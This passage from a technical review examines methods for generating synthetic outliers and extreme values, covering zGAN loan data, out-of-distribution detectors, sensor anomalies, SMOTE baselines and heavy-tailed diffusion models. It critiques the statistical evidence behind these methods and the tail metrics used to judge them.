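The table below compares BOOD with three other methods. DreamOOD, from 2023, uses the same kind of diffusion model but starts from unlikely features instead of attacking likely ones. Scores are averaged over five outlier sets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes.

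| Method | CIFAR-100, detected | AUC | Accuracy | ImageNet-100, detected | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's confidence | 19.9% | 0.765 | 79.0% | 51.9% | 0.900 | 87.6% |
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 12.6% | 0.692 | 70.1% | 14.6% | 0.670 | 79.5% |
| DreamOOD | 59.7% | 0.902 | 78.9% | 61.2% | 0.920 | 87.5% |
| BOOD | 89.3% | 0.974 | 78.0% | 64.6% | 0.924 | 87.9% |

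Lee and colleagues' GAN did worse than an ordinary classifier on both datasets and lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. Their own tests had fewer classes and simpler images. BOOD had a large lead on CIFAR-100 but beat DreamOOD by only about three points on ImageNet-100.

The two methods differ in their training data as well as in how they generate images. Lee and colleagues' GAN learned only from the familiar images, whereas BOOD's diffusion model had already learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures, which probably included many things that resemble the test outliers. A comparable pretrained model may not exist for rainfall records or flight data.

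BOOD also searches for boundaries between classes, which differ from the edge of the data. In the two-cluster example, its attack would always move points into the gap, never toward the outer sides. With 100 classes, an attack can leave a class in many more directions, so coverage is probably better.

### What held-out classes can show

Developers tested each detector described here on images they had chosen. The results measure how well the detector finds the kind of outlier in those images, and they often do not carry over to other kinds.

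Results varied widely in Lee and colleagues' experiments with real training outliers. A CIFAR-10 classifier that trained on SVHN as its outliers detected 99.8% of new SVHN images but only 9.9% of TinyImageNet images, less than the 13.6% detected without outlier training. An SVHN classifier that trained on CIFAR-10 as its outliers detected essentially all images from every other set. Varied photographs may teach a classifier more about unfamiliar images than house numbers do, or house numbers may be easier to separate from other images.

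Visibly strange outliers are not always the easiest to detect, either. OMASGAN's AUC was 0.85 on left-out digits, 0.83 on clothing and 0.71 on Japanese characters. On ImageNet-100, BOOD detected 82% of the images from a collection of plants and animals but only 48% of those showing textures. A method that measures distance to the nearest training features detected 87% of the textures but did worse than BOOD on the other three sets.

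In their TailGAN paper, Dionelis and colleagues criticized the leave-one-out test because real anomalies do not come from a finite list of classes. A digit left out of training is also still a clean image from the same source as the others, while a scanner fault or a new kind of document could look quite different. In *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) compared many generation methods and found that their quality varied widely between datasets. They also note that the number of generated outliers affects a detector's decision boundary, and that many developers of these methods do not discuss how many to generate.

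A better test would use several unrelated kinds of outlier and keep some of them out of all tuning. It would also include rare but genuine inputs, because the usual score may not show that a detector rejects them. A detector can meet the standard of passing 95% of familiar inputs regardless of which 5% it rejects. If it rejects the wettest 5% of days, it still meets the standard, but the flood model receives no data from storms.

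## Does adding generated outliers to training data improve predictions?

A detector only decides which inputs reach the flood model. The model must still predict well for a record storm, even if its training data contain no storm that large. Gu and colleagues present synthetic data as a way to add the extreme examples that a real record lacks. Credit scoring offers a direct test of this idea, because a lender may train a model on loans from calm years and need it to work during a currency crash or a war.

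### How zGAN produces outliers

Azimi, Boboeva and colleagues (2024), in *zGAN*, describe a generator of loan records that the company zypl.ai built. Each record combines facts about one borrower, such as age and loan size, with figures for the whole economy, such as the exchange rate. The system has four parts:

- A GAN trains on real records and generates ordinary synthetic ones.
- A separate module draws extreme values for the economic columns from a distribution that the user fits by hand. It uses covariances, so that inflation and the exchange rate, for example, can jump together. These come from the real data or from a variational autoencoder that generates similar covariance matrices.
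- A classifier trained on real loans predicts whether each synthetic borrower defaults.
- A privacy filter removes generated records that match real ones.

The outliers never pass through the discriminator, so adversarial training doesn't affect how realistic they are. Their realism depends on the hand-fitted distribution. Users can choose a normal, Laplace, Weibull, Gumbel or Lévy distribution, and only the Lévy has a power-law tail.

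For their outlier experiment, Azimi and colleagues chose the normal distribution and values about three standard deviations from the mean. Such outliers are mild, since nine in ten normal draws beyond three standard deviations lie within 3.64 standard deviations of the mean. *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers* (Varshavskiy, Boboeva and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, reports that a dollar cost 7.73 somoni on average in its Tajik loan data, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Three standard deviations above the mean is 11.02 somoni, but the real data already reach 11.41.

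The privacy filter is probably weaker than Azimi and colleagues suggest. It compares SHA-256 hashes, codes that change completely if a single digit of the record changes. Unless the system rounds the records first, the filter catches only exact copies, so a copy whose loan amount differs by one somoni would pass.

### Labels for events that never happened

Training a classifier on generated borrowers requires labeling each one as defaulting or not, but they have no real outcomes to use as labels. zGAN takes the labels from a model of ordinary cases. Suppose 6% of borrowers default in normal years and 30% would default in a currency crash. If the real data contain no crash, the label model has no data from which to estimate the 30% rate.

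The suggested label model, CatBoost, combines many decision trees. A tree splits each column at thresholds, and its prediction stays constant beyond the last threshold. CatBoost would therefore treat an exchange rate of 20 somoni like the highest rates in its training data and label about 6% of the crash borrowers as defaulters. A classifier trained on these rows would learn that a crash does not raise default risk, and adding more of them would reinforce the error.

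*Beyond Empirical Support* takes the label from a real example instead. It moves an unusual example further from the data and keeps the result only if its internal code still points in nearly the same direction as the code for its class, because a rare point may have drifted toward another class. The approach suits images better than loans, since a dog in strange lighting is still a dog, but a crisis can turn a reliable borrower into a defaulter.

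A flood modeller can do better by computing the water level for an unrecorded storm with a physical simulation. Lenders have no comparable law for predicting defaults, but an analyst could assume a default rate for each crisis scenario, and other people could at least examine and dispute that assumption.

### What zGAN's experiments found

Azimi and colleagues first tested the GAN without added outliers. They trained classifiers on 4,000 generated records and tested them on real ones, using nine private loan datasets and the public Titanic passenger list. They scored the classifiers by AUC, with defaulters (or Titanic survivors) as the cases to detect.

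zGAN's data gave a higher AUC than data from three neural rivals on eight of the ten datasets. The rivals were CTGAN, a standard GAN for tables; CopulaGAN, a variant of it; and TVAE, a variational autoencoder. But Synthpop, a statistical program without a neural network, beat zGAN on four of the eight datasets where it produced usable results. Once Synthpop is included, zGAN was best on five datasets out of ten. Real data beat zGAN on all ten, by 0.039 on average. Part of that gap may come from size, because some of the real training sets were far larger than 4,000 records.

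#### Gains without outliers

In a second test, Azimi and colleagues trained classifiers on the earlier half of each loan record and tested them on the later half. On dataset A1, generated data helped considerably:

| Training data for A1 | Median AUC on later loans |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.6100 |
| zGAN | 0.6738 |
| CTGAN | 0.7077 |

None of these training sets contained added outliers, and CTGAN's gain (0.0977) was larger than zGAN's (0.0638). Azimi and colleagues themselves suggest that the improvement does not depend on which GAN supplies the data. It may occur because a GAN blurs patterns specific to the training period that would otherwise mislead the classifier later.

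The benefit was smaller when the first 80% of the record was available for training. The best mix of real and zGAN data then raised AUC on dataset A1 by only 0.0189. On dataset A9, generated data had helped with the half-and-half split, but with the larger training set the best mix scored 0.8304, below the 0.8555 for real data alone. The test periods also differed, so the amount of real data may not fully explain the change.

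#### The outlier test

The test of outliers used only A9, which has 2,721 loans. One zGAN trained on loans from before 2022 and generated 80 datasets for each proportion of outliers in the economic columns. Classifiers trained on these datasets and then ranked real loans from 2022 and 2023. The table gives a selection of the results, with p-values for the change from no outliers:

| Outliers | Median AUC | Range | p-value |
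|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7020 | 0.6154–0.8194 | — |
| 3% | 0.7116 | 0.6130–0.7694 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.7147 | 0.5858–0.7890 | 0.04 |
| 6% | 0.7096 | 0.6371–0.7853 | 0.07 |
| 6.3% | 0.6966 | 0.5838–0.7875 | 0.59 |
| 6.6% | 0.7079 | 0.5985–0.7650 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.6962 | 0.5736–0.7769 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.6862 | 0.5706–0.7947 | 0.0003 |

Azimi and colleagues conclude that adding 5% outliers significantly improves the classifier. The gain is 0.0127, but the median falls by 0.0130 when the proportion of outliers rises from 6% to 6.3%, then recovers most of that at 6.6%. Such a small change in the proportion should hardly matter, so swings of this size, including the gain at 5%, are probably noise.

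They also tried fourteen proportions of outliers. If outliers had no effect and the fourteen tests were independent, there would be about a 42% chance of at least one p-value as low as the one for the 5% proportion. This figure is rough because the tests share a comparison group. The standard Bonferroni correction for fourteen tests requires a p-value below 0.0036, and only the drop at the 100% proportion meets that threshold.

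Even a very low p-value would be weak evidence about future borrowers, because the repeated runs reuse the same test loans and the same trained GAN. A9 contains only about 150 defaults. Even if all of them fell in the test period, an AUC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.024, almost twice the reported gain. Comparing two classifiers on the same loans cancels some of this error, but the gain might still not carry over to other years if 2022 and 2023 were unusual.

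The economic columns contain even less information than the number of loans suggests. According to Varshavskiy and colleagues, A9 comes from Azerbaijan and has only 24 distinct values for consumer prices, presumably one per month. The covariances are therefore estimated from about 24 months at most. The classifier also seems to depend little on these columns, since filling them entirely with outliers lowered AUC by only 0.016.

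The experiment does not show whether adding outliers to a lender's real data helps. Azimi and colleagues describe training these classifiers on synthetic datasets and give no score for real data with the same split. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the loan data is private. All seven researchers worked for zypl.ai, which has reserved the commercial rights to zGAN, but the paper declares no conflict of interest.

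### The follow-up

In 2025, Varshavskiy and colleagues, most of them from the same company, ran a broader test comparing classifiers trained on real loans with classifiers trained on an equal mix of real and zGAN records. The experiments with outliers covered eight kinds of classifier and four datasets, from Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and the public records of the lender Lending Club.

They measured success with a new score, Stabilization Uplift, which combines AUC before and after an economic shock. One factor in it is

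1 / (1 + e^(−100·(AUC after − AUC before)))

for the new classifier. This factor is 0.5 if the shock leaves AUC unchanged and 0.007 if AUC falls by 0.05. The full formula can therefore give strange results, as in these two invented cases with a moderate shift in the data:

| AUC before and after, real data | AUC before and after, mixed data | Gain after the shock | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.805 | 0.005 | 0.61 |
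| 0.80, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

In the second case, the generated data halve the damage from the shock, but the uplift is about a hundredth of that in the first.

The earlier success with 5% outliers did not carry over to this measure. Compared with generated data without outliers, adding 5% lowered the uplift in 14 of the 32 combinations of classifier and dataset and raised it in three. In the other 15, the uplift was zero with or without outliers. With 10% outliers, the uplift rose in 11 combinations and fell in nine.

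Varshavskiy and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, partly because 10 of the 12 best results (83%) came from training with outliers. But seven of the eight settings they tried included outliers, so about 88% of the best results would still come from those settings if outliers made no difference. The study also does not compare adding outliers with simpler methods, such as giving rare cases more weight.

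### Anomalies on demand in a data centre

Pérez, Arroba and Moya (2022), in *Data augmentation through multivariate scenario forecasting in Data Centers*, obtained outliers from the generator itself. Their data came from readings taken every ten minutes by 35 temperature and humidity sensors in a data centre near Madrid. Overheating the servers to collect unusual data could damage them.

Their GAN receives a sensor's recent readings and eight random numbers (the latent noise), and generates the next reading. Feeding each output back as input extends the series to four hours. To create an anomaly, they raise the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 8 for one chosen step. This increases the typical length of the noise vector from about 2.8 to 23, far above the lengths seen in training. Some, but not all, of the resulting series contain a sudden change in temperature.

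The forecasting target is the next reading in the series, so no separate model has to supply labels. But after an anomaly, that reading comes from a generator that has learned little about how a real room recovers.

Pérez and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the next reading and tested it on real data. The errors are mean squared errors:

| Training data | Temperature error | Humidity error |
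|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.0738 | 0.0094 |
| Real and generated | 0.0525 | 0.0087 |
| Real and generated, 5% anomalies | 0.0532 | 0.0078 |
| Real and generated, 10% anomalies | 0.0584 | 0.0086 |

Adding ordinary generated data to the training data lowered the temperature error by 29%. Including anomalies made this reduction smaller, and their effect on humidity predictions was within the reported uncertainty. Anomalies helped when the network trained on generated data alone, where making 10% of the data anomalies reduced the temperature error from 0.106 to 0.090, but training on real data still worked better.

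Pérez and colleagues added anomalies to make their model reliable in unusual conditions, not to improve its forecasts in ordinary ones. Their experiment only checked that the anomalies did not worsen the model's normal performance. They explain that the original data contained no remarkable anomalies to test on, but their threshold for an anomaly is a change of 1.2 °C between readings, and the largest change in the real data was 11.9 °C. Scoring the model separately on such jumps might have given some evidence about its robustness.

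### Cheaper alternatives

Generated data have often brought modest gains. *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* (Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 128 papers and found that adding GAN samples to training data improved detectors only slightly. Simpler methods may do as well with far fewer resources.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each rare case by a fixed factor and creates no new data. SMOTE, a method from 2002, picks a rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours, then places a new point at random on the line between them. From storms of (100, 90) and (140, 120), it might create (120, 105). It cannot create a storm larger than the largest in the record.

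*Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) compared more than 40 such methods on 57 datasets with unequal classes, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. With two classes, a standard classifier averaged 60.9. Methods that add or remove rows, including SMOTE, averaged 60.8, while methods that reweight cases or change the loss averaged 68.4. With more than two classes, the standard classifier scored 74.6, better than the average of either group of methods, though SMOTE and reweighting each scored 75.8.

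GANs have also done poorly against SMOTE in a direct comparison. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested CTGAN, TVAE and a diffusion model on eight datasets, with 200 to 20,000 training rows. Shrivastava published the main hypothesis, methods and criteria for failure before running the full experiment. Classifiers were trained only on generated data and tested on real data. In 23 of the 24 pairings of a dataset with a neural generator, the generator never beat the best simple method by more than the variation between runs. SMOTE took 0.1 seconds to fit, compared with 44 seconds for CTGAN.

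Despite its advantage, SMOTE protected privacy less than CTGAN, because its points lie so close to real records. An attacker trying to tell whether a given person was in the training data had an AUC of 0.740 against SMOTE and 0.504, close to chance, against CTGAN. The ranking was also less clear on four datasets that were small to begin with, where neural generators came first on two and tied for first on a third.

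Diffusion models have had better results elsewhere. *TabSCM* (2026) used several generators to add cases to the smaller class in an income dataset and a home-equity credit dataset. The diffusion models outperformed SMOTE and a related method, ADASYN. On the credit data, they returned the classifier's error rates to those it had with naturally balanced classes.

None of these three studies tested generated outliers. Shrivastava replaced all the real training data with generated data, and the other two studies concern rare classes, not extreme values. A borrower who defaults, for example, belongs to a rare class but may have an ordinary income and an ordinary loan. The poor results for GANs and the good results for diffusion models therefore do not prove whether generated storms are useful.

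### A fair test

A convincing experiment would train the same classifier on several versions of the data, with equal tuning effort for each. All versions except the first two would contain the same number of added rows.

| Training data | What beating it would establish |
|---|---|
| Real data | The generated outliers help at all |
| Real data with extra weight on rare cases | The new rows matter, not just the added emphasis |
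| Real data plus SMOTE points or noisy copies | The outliers do more than fill in or blur the record |
| Real data plus ordinary GAN samples | The gain comes from the outliers |
| Real data plus outliers from a fitted distribution, with no GAN | The GAN contributes something |

The last comparison matters especially for zGAN, whose outlier module could work without the GAN.

The test data should be real and come from a later period than all the training data. The generator, the label model and the fitted distribution must not use any test data. Otherwise, a gain may simply reflect leaked test records, as could have happened with TailBooster's flight data. The experiment also needs several datasets whose later periods contain real shocks, since a single crisis could favour one method by chance.

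Researchers should fix the proportion of outliers before they see the test results. They could take it from earlier work, such as zGAN's 5%, or choose it on a validation period between the training and test periods. Publishing the plan in advance makes it harder to select a lucky result. Shrivastava predicted that the ranking of the neural generators would be unstable on small datasets, and because he had set a numerical criterion, he had to report that the prediction failed. Researchers should also train the generator several times from scratch, because drawing many datasets from one trained GAN hides the differences between training runs.

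Ordinary and extreme cases need separate scores because an overall average can hide large improvements or serious harm on the extreme ones. Suppose a flood model is tested on 990 ordinary days and 10 extreme ones, and the extreme days matter most. Adding generated storms to the training data reduces the average error on extreme days from 80 to 60 cm and raises it on ordinary days from 10 to 10.1 cm, but the overall average only falls from 10.7 to 10.6 cm. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) similarly uses separate scores for familiar and shifted data when testing models pretrained on many tables, and reports lower performance on the shifted data.

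For loans, the test should also check whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks borrowers. If a crisis doubles every borrower's risk, the ranking stays the same and AUC may not change, but a bank that relied on the old probabilities would expect only half as many defaults as actually occur.

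## How far can generated extremes be trusted when real ones are scarce?

Testing on extreme cases requires real extremes, and a short record may contain none. In 1,000 independent observations, an event with probability 0.001 is absent about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), appears once about 37% of the time, and appears at least twice about 26% of the time. A generator that copied the record perfectly would therefore put the event's probability at 0, 0.001, or at least 0.002, depending on chance.

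Generating more samples does not correct the error that comes from having few real extremes, because a generator adds only its assumptions to the data it was trained on. If an event with a true probability of 0.001 happens to occur twice in 1,000 observations, a generator that reproduces that frequency will produce about 2,000 such events in a million samples, give or take 45. The estimate of 0.002 then looks accurate to about 2%, although it is twice the true probability.

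Good assumptions do help, but they leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that heavy rain follows the GPD from the earlier example exactly, with a threshold of 50 mm that 5% of wet days exceed, a scale of 10 and a shape of 0.2. A record of 1,000 wet days has about 50 values above the threshold. The table compares the approximate standard error from fitting the GPD to those 50 values with the error from reading the level off a million generated days:

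| Chance per wet day | True level | Error from the short record | Error from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 109 mm | 17 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 1 in 10,000 | 173 mm | 64 mm | 3.5 mm |
| 1 in 100,000 | 275 mm | 179 mm | 17 mm |

Generating more days would reduce only the numbers in the last column. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, call the number of values above the threshold the effective sample size, which is 50 here, not 1,000.

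### Why common scores miss the problem

Because FID depends only on means and covariances, a generator can achieve a perfect score of zero and still get the tail badly wrong. For example, a single feature might follow a standard Gaussian in the generated images and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, in the real images. Both distributions have the same mean and variance, so FID is zero.

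| Chance of exceeding | Generated (Gaussian) | Real (Student-t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0069 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0016 |

The generator produces values above 5 about 5,600 times too rarely.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another common score, compares the similarity of points within each dataset with the similarity of points across datasets. Cherkaoui and colleagues used a version in which the similarity of any two points is at most 1. If a generator replaces the most extreme 0.1% of cases with ordinary ones, the squared MMD rises by at most 2 × 0.001², or 0.000002. Their best diffusion model for 50 variables scored about 0.001, so an omission of that size would be too small to notice in the score.

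### Checks that look at the tail

Gu and colleagues argue that synthetic extremes need measures designed for extremes instead of tests of general similarity. The simplest is quantile error, which compares the real and generated levels at a chosen rarity. If the generator in the rainfall example puts the 1-in-1,000 level at 90 mm instead of 109 mm, its quantile error is 18%.

Exceedance counts measure the same fault as a frequency. Real rain exceeds 90 mm on 2.6 days in 1,000, so anyone who relied on the generator would underestimate the frequency of such days by a factor of 2.6. Cherkaoui and colleagues turn these counts into a score:

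average over variables of |log(s/r)|

Here r is the share of real values above a high real quantile, and s is the share of generated values above the same level. The score is 0.69 if the generator produces half or twice as many extremes as the real data. A tiny constant in both shares keeps the score finite when the generator produces no extremes. In that case, the score at a 1-in-1,000 level is 20.7.

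Both checks need many real cases. Measuring the frequency of a 1-in-1,000 event with a standard error of 20% requires about 25 events, and so about 25,000 held-out observations, which is more than the 18,260 in 50 years of daily data.

A generator can match the tail at each gauge and still get the joint extremes wrong. Suppose two gauges each exceed a high threshold on 1% of days. If their extremes always coincide, both gauges exceed their thresholds on 1% of days, but if the extremes are independent, they do so on only 0.01%. Both cases pass the same single-gauge checks, so a joint test has to count the days when both gauges are extreme. Engelke and colleagues cite a 2023 result that ordinary generators with ReLU activations confine their largest events to a finite set of directions.

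Another check is whether the generator can predict how often extremes larger than any in its training data occur. Training on a small part of the record and testing on the rest, as Huster and colleagues did, is better than deleting the largest storms from the training data, because a generator that correctly learned the remaining data would not produce the deleted storms. With 5 years for training and 45 for testing, a once-in-ten-years storm is missing from the training data about 61% of the time, but the test period contains only four or five such storms.

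Training and test data should also come from separate periods. Cherkaoui and colleagues used hourly rainfall data for 150 US cities and randomly assigned hours to training or testing. One hour of a storm could be in the training set and the next in the test set, so their test does not show how a model handles storms it has never seen.

### Does heavy-tailed noise help diffusion models?

Pareto GAN's heavy-tailed noise improved the generated tails of single variables. Cherkaoui and colleagues studied whether such noise also works for diffusion models, using two designs called DLPM and t-EDM. DLPM uses noise from a family of power-law distributions that includes the Cauchy, and t-EDM uses Student-t noise.

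They compare an error bound for DLPM with one for a Gaussian model. A diffusion model starts generating from pure noise, which differs slightly from fully noised data. If T is the length of the noising process, the resulting error falls as 1/√T for the Gaussian model and as e^(−cT) for DLPM, where c is a positive constant. But DLPM's bound also multiplies the training error by T, because each step of generation can add an error. If each of 128 steps misplaces 0.1% of the probability and no errors cancel, the final error is 12%.

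We can learn little about heavy tails themselves from this comparison. Cherkaoui and colleagues attribute DLPM's fast start to a noise schedule that makes the original data fade exponentially, not to the heavy-tailed noise. Errors can also build up over the steps of a Gaussian model, but the Gaussian bound treats time as continuous and omits these errors. Cherkaoui and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two bounds does not show which model has the larger actual error.

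Cherkaoui and colleagues compared DLPM and t-EDM with three Gaussian methods on two simulated datasets of 150 heavy-tailed variables, the rainfall data, and the sizes of US wildfires. They also ran each heavy-tailed model with every network weight set to zero. Such a model has learned nothing, so any realistic tail must come from its noise and sampling procedure.

On the simulated data, t-EDM scored almost the same with and without its trained network, so its tail came from the noise, not training. DLPM did learn from the simulated data, but its tails were poor on that data and much better on eastern US rainfall. The Gaussian methods were competitive up to about the 1-in-100 level, and on the simulated data they were better at the 1-in-10,000 level. Both heavy-tailed models clearly beat their zero-weight versions on wildfire sizes, which have only one variable.

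The amount of data may explain part of this pattern. In a separate test averaged over five runs, a Gaussian model had a lower (better) MMD than DLPM with up to 1,000 training records, whether the data had 5, 30 or 50 variables. With 10,000 records, DLPM was better for 5 and 30 variables but still worse for 50. However, MMD measures overall fit, so this test does not show which model reproduced the tail better.

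Cherkaoui and colleagues also tested rare image classes, because earlier work had suggested that heavy-tailed noise would help models generate them. The standard Gaussian model produced rare classes at 56% of their rate in real images, compared with 11% for DLPM and 6% for t-EDM, which both use heavy-tailed noise. This test did not cover extreme values.

The case against heavy-tailed noise is not settled, because the main results come from one training run per model and neither model's noise exactly matched the tail of the simulated data. The data had a tail index of 1.7, while DLPM's noise had an index of 1.8 and t-EDM's had 2.2. The experiments do show that a plausible tail index in the noise is not enough to make a diffusion model learn 150 variables well.

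#### Starting from the right tail

Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, keep the Gaussian noise and change the starting point of generation. (Score-based models are a class of diffusion models.) They proved that, for any data distribution,

KL(p_δ ‖ p_gen) ≤ KL(p_T ‖ p_start) + training error + step error

where p_δ is the data with a little noise left in, p_T is the fully noised data, and p_start and p_gen are the distributions from which generation starts and at which it ends.

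Adding Gaussian noise to heavy-tailed data leaves the tail heavy, so a Gaussian starting distribution always has the wrong tail. This mismatch makes the first term infinite only if the data have infinite variance, which for a power law means a tail index of 2 or less. Fassina and colleagues say the term is infinite for heavy-tailed data, but their own test data had an index of 3, for which it is finite.

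They replace the Gaussian starting distribution with a normalizing flow, an invertible generator trained on noised data. A second theorem bounds the flow's error by a multiple of the best error its design allows, plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. But the theorem holds only if the flow's tails are compatible with the data's. A flow built on Gaussian noise fails that condition for power-law data, so the user again has to supply a suitable tail.

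The main test used a mixture of four two-dimensional Student-t distributions with three degrees of freedom, the same number as the flow's noise. With 10,000 training points and a million generated ones, starting from the flow reproduced the tail much better than starting from a Gaussian, up to the 1-in-10,000 level. The training data contain only about one point beyond that level in a given direction, so most of the accuracy there must have come from the tail the researchers had built into the noise.

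The Gaussian start was also too narrow, a problem unrelated to tails. Fassina and colleagues began generation from a moderate noise level, between 0.8 and 1.24, and gave the Gaussian that standard deviation. The noised data are wider, because the original data already have a standard deviation of 1. At the lowest noise level, the Gaussian should have had a standard deviation of about 1.28 instead of 0.8. Its error in the bulk of the distribution fell from 0.074 to 0.027 as the noise level rose, while the flow's stayed near 0.012. Some of the gap between them therefore came from the Gaussian's width, and a Gaussian of the right width would have been a fairer comparison.

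The theorem also assumes an accurate denoising network. Fassina and colleagues leave open when such a network can be learned from heavy-tailed data, especially in higher dimensions.

### Estimates that change during training

A generator's tail can also depend on when training stops. *Diachronic Sample Integration* tests pooling samples from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points in one training run. The researchers repeated Tail-GAN's experiments with five assets and measured the average relative error in VaR and ES at the 5% level. Every generator produced 1,000 price paths, and the pooled versions drew 50 from each of 20 checkpoints.

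| Method | Simulated assets | Real prices |
|---|---|---|
| Training data alone, no generator | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Diffusion model, one checkpoint | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Diffusion model, pooled | 3.7% | 10.6% |
| Tail-GAN, one checkpoint | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Tail-GAN, pooled | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| Wasserstein GAN, one checkpoint | 17.3% | 29.9% |
| Wasserstein GAN, pooled | 16.6% | 28.5% |

Pooling halved the diffusion model's error but hardly helped either GAN. An approximate formula explains how this can happen:

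mean squared error ≈ b² + v/K + sampling error

Here b is the error that all checkpoints share, v is the variance of the part that fluctuates between them, and K is the effective number of independent checkpoints. With b = 2 and v = 36, and ignoring sampling error, one checkpoint has a typical error of 6.3, and pooling 20 independent checkpoints reduces this to 2.4. Pooling more checkpoints cannot reduce it below 2. If the checkpoints all make the same mistakes, K stays at 1 and pooling has no effect.

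For the diffusion model, the errors of widely spaced checkpoints were nearly independent, and K was 95% of the actual number of checkpoints. For the Wasserstein GAN, about 85% of checkpoints erred in the same direction on a typical trading strategy. The researchers attribute Tail-GAN's small gain to strong correlation between checkpoints. But their diagnostics show a much larger shared error for Tail-GAN than for the Wasserstein GAN, which is the opposite of the ranking in the table. The explanation for the GANs is therefore uncertain.

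Even after pooling, the diffusion model estimated VaR and ES about as accurately as direct calculation from the training data, doing slightly worse on the simulated assets and slightly better on real prices. This is consistent with the sample-size argument for a generator that makes no assumption about the tail. The tests covered only the 1%, 5% and 10% levels, where the training data already contain examples.

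Comparing checkpoints is still an easy way to find unreliable estimates. If the 1-in-1,000 storm is 90 mm at one checkpoint and 150 mm at the next, neither figure is very reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that an estimate is right, because every checkpoint trained on the same record and the same storms may be absent from all of their outputs.

### When extrapolation is justified

Engelke and colleagues note that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee there needs an assumption. For a single variable, the GPD approximation is a fairly mild assumption, but a short record may have too few values above a threshold high enough for the approximation to hold. The stress-law guarantees also require the exact tail index.

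Generating joint extremes requires a further assumption about whether extremes keep occurring together as they become rarer. Data at moderate levels may not show whether they do. Suppose rainfall at two gauges has Gaussian dependence with a correlation of 0.8. When gauge A exceeds its 1-in-20 level, gauge B also exceeds its own about 49% of the time. This falls to about 26% at the 1-in-1,000 level and about 13% at the 1-in-100,000 level, and approaches zero at still rarer levels. A generator that applied the 49% rate at every level would produce joint 1-in-1,000 storms almost twice as often as it should.

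WA-GAN and similar models do not suit variables whose extremes coincide less often as the threshold rises, because each extreme eventually involves only one variable. Engelke and colleagues describe alternatives for this case, including one that models how quickly the tail falls in each direction. A user can plot the joint frequency against the threshold to check whether it falls, but data are scarcest at the highest thresholds, where the answer matters most.

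Some prediction tasks need no generated extremes. Engelke and colleagues describe classifiers that train only on the largest real observations and use only their direction. The method assumes that size and direction become independent in the tail of each class, and that both classes still occur there. Under these and some technical conditions, the best classifier that uses only direction becomes nearly as accurate as any classifier could be as the inputs grow more extreme. In the two-gauge record, the storm (212, 195) and the fault (212, 0) point in very different directions. A classifier that had learned this difference from smaller storms and faults could therefore recognize a storm of (300, 280), larger than any in its training data.

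All these methods assume that future extremes come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A changing climate breaks that assumption. In the GPD example, if every day's rainfall increased by 10%, it would exceed the old 1-in-1,000 level of 109 mm about 1.6 times as often. The next 1,000 wet days would contain 1.6 such storms on average instead of one, a difference far too small to notice. New trading rules or new kinds of investor can break the same assumption in a market by changing how losses spread.

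A generator trained on the old record cannot reveal such a change, however well it passed its tests. A user can fit a trend to the tail, but this adds another uncertain parameter to estimate from a small sample. Scenarios set by hand, as in zGAN, can represent new conditions only as well as the analyst understands them. Physical simulations can add information that the record lacks. In weather forecasting, Engelke and colleagues report that physical models generalize better to record-breaking events than models trained on past data.
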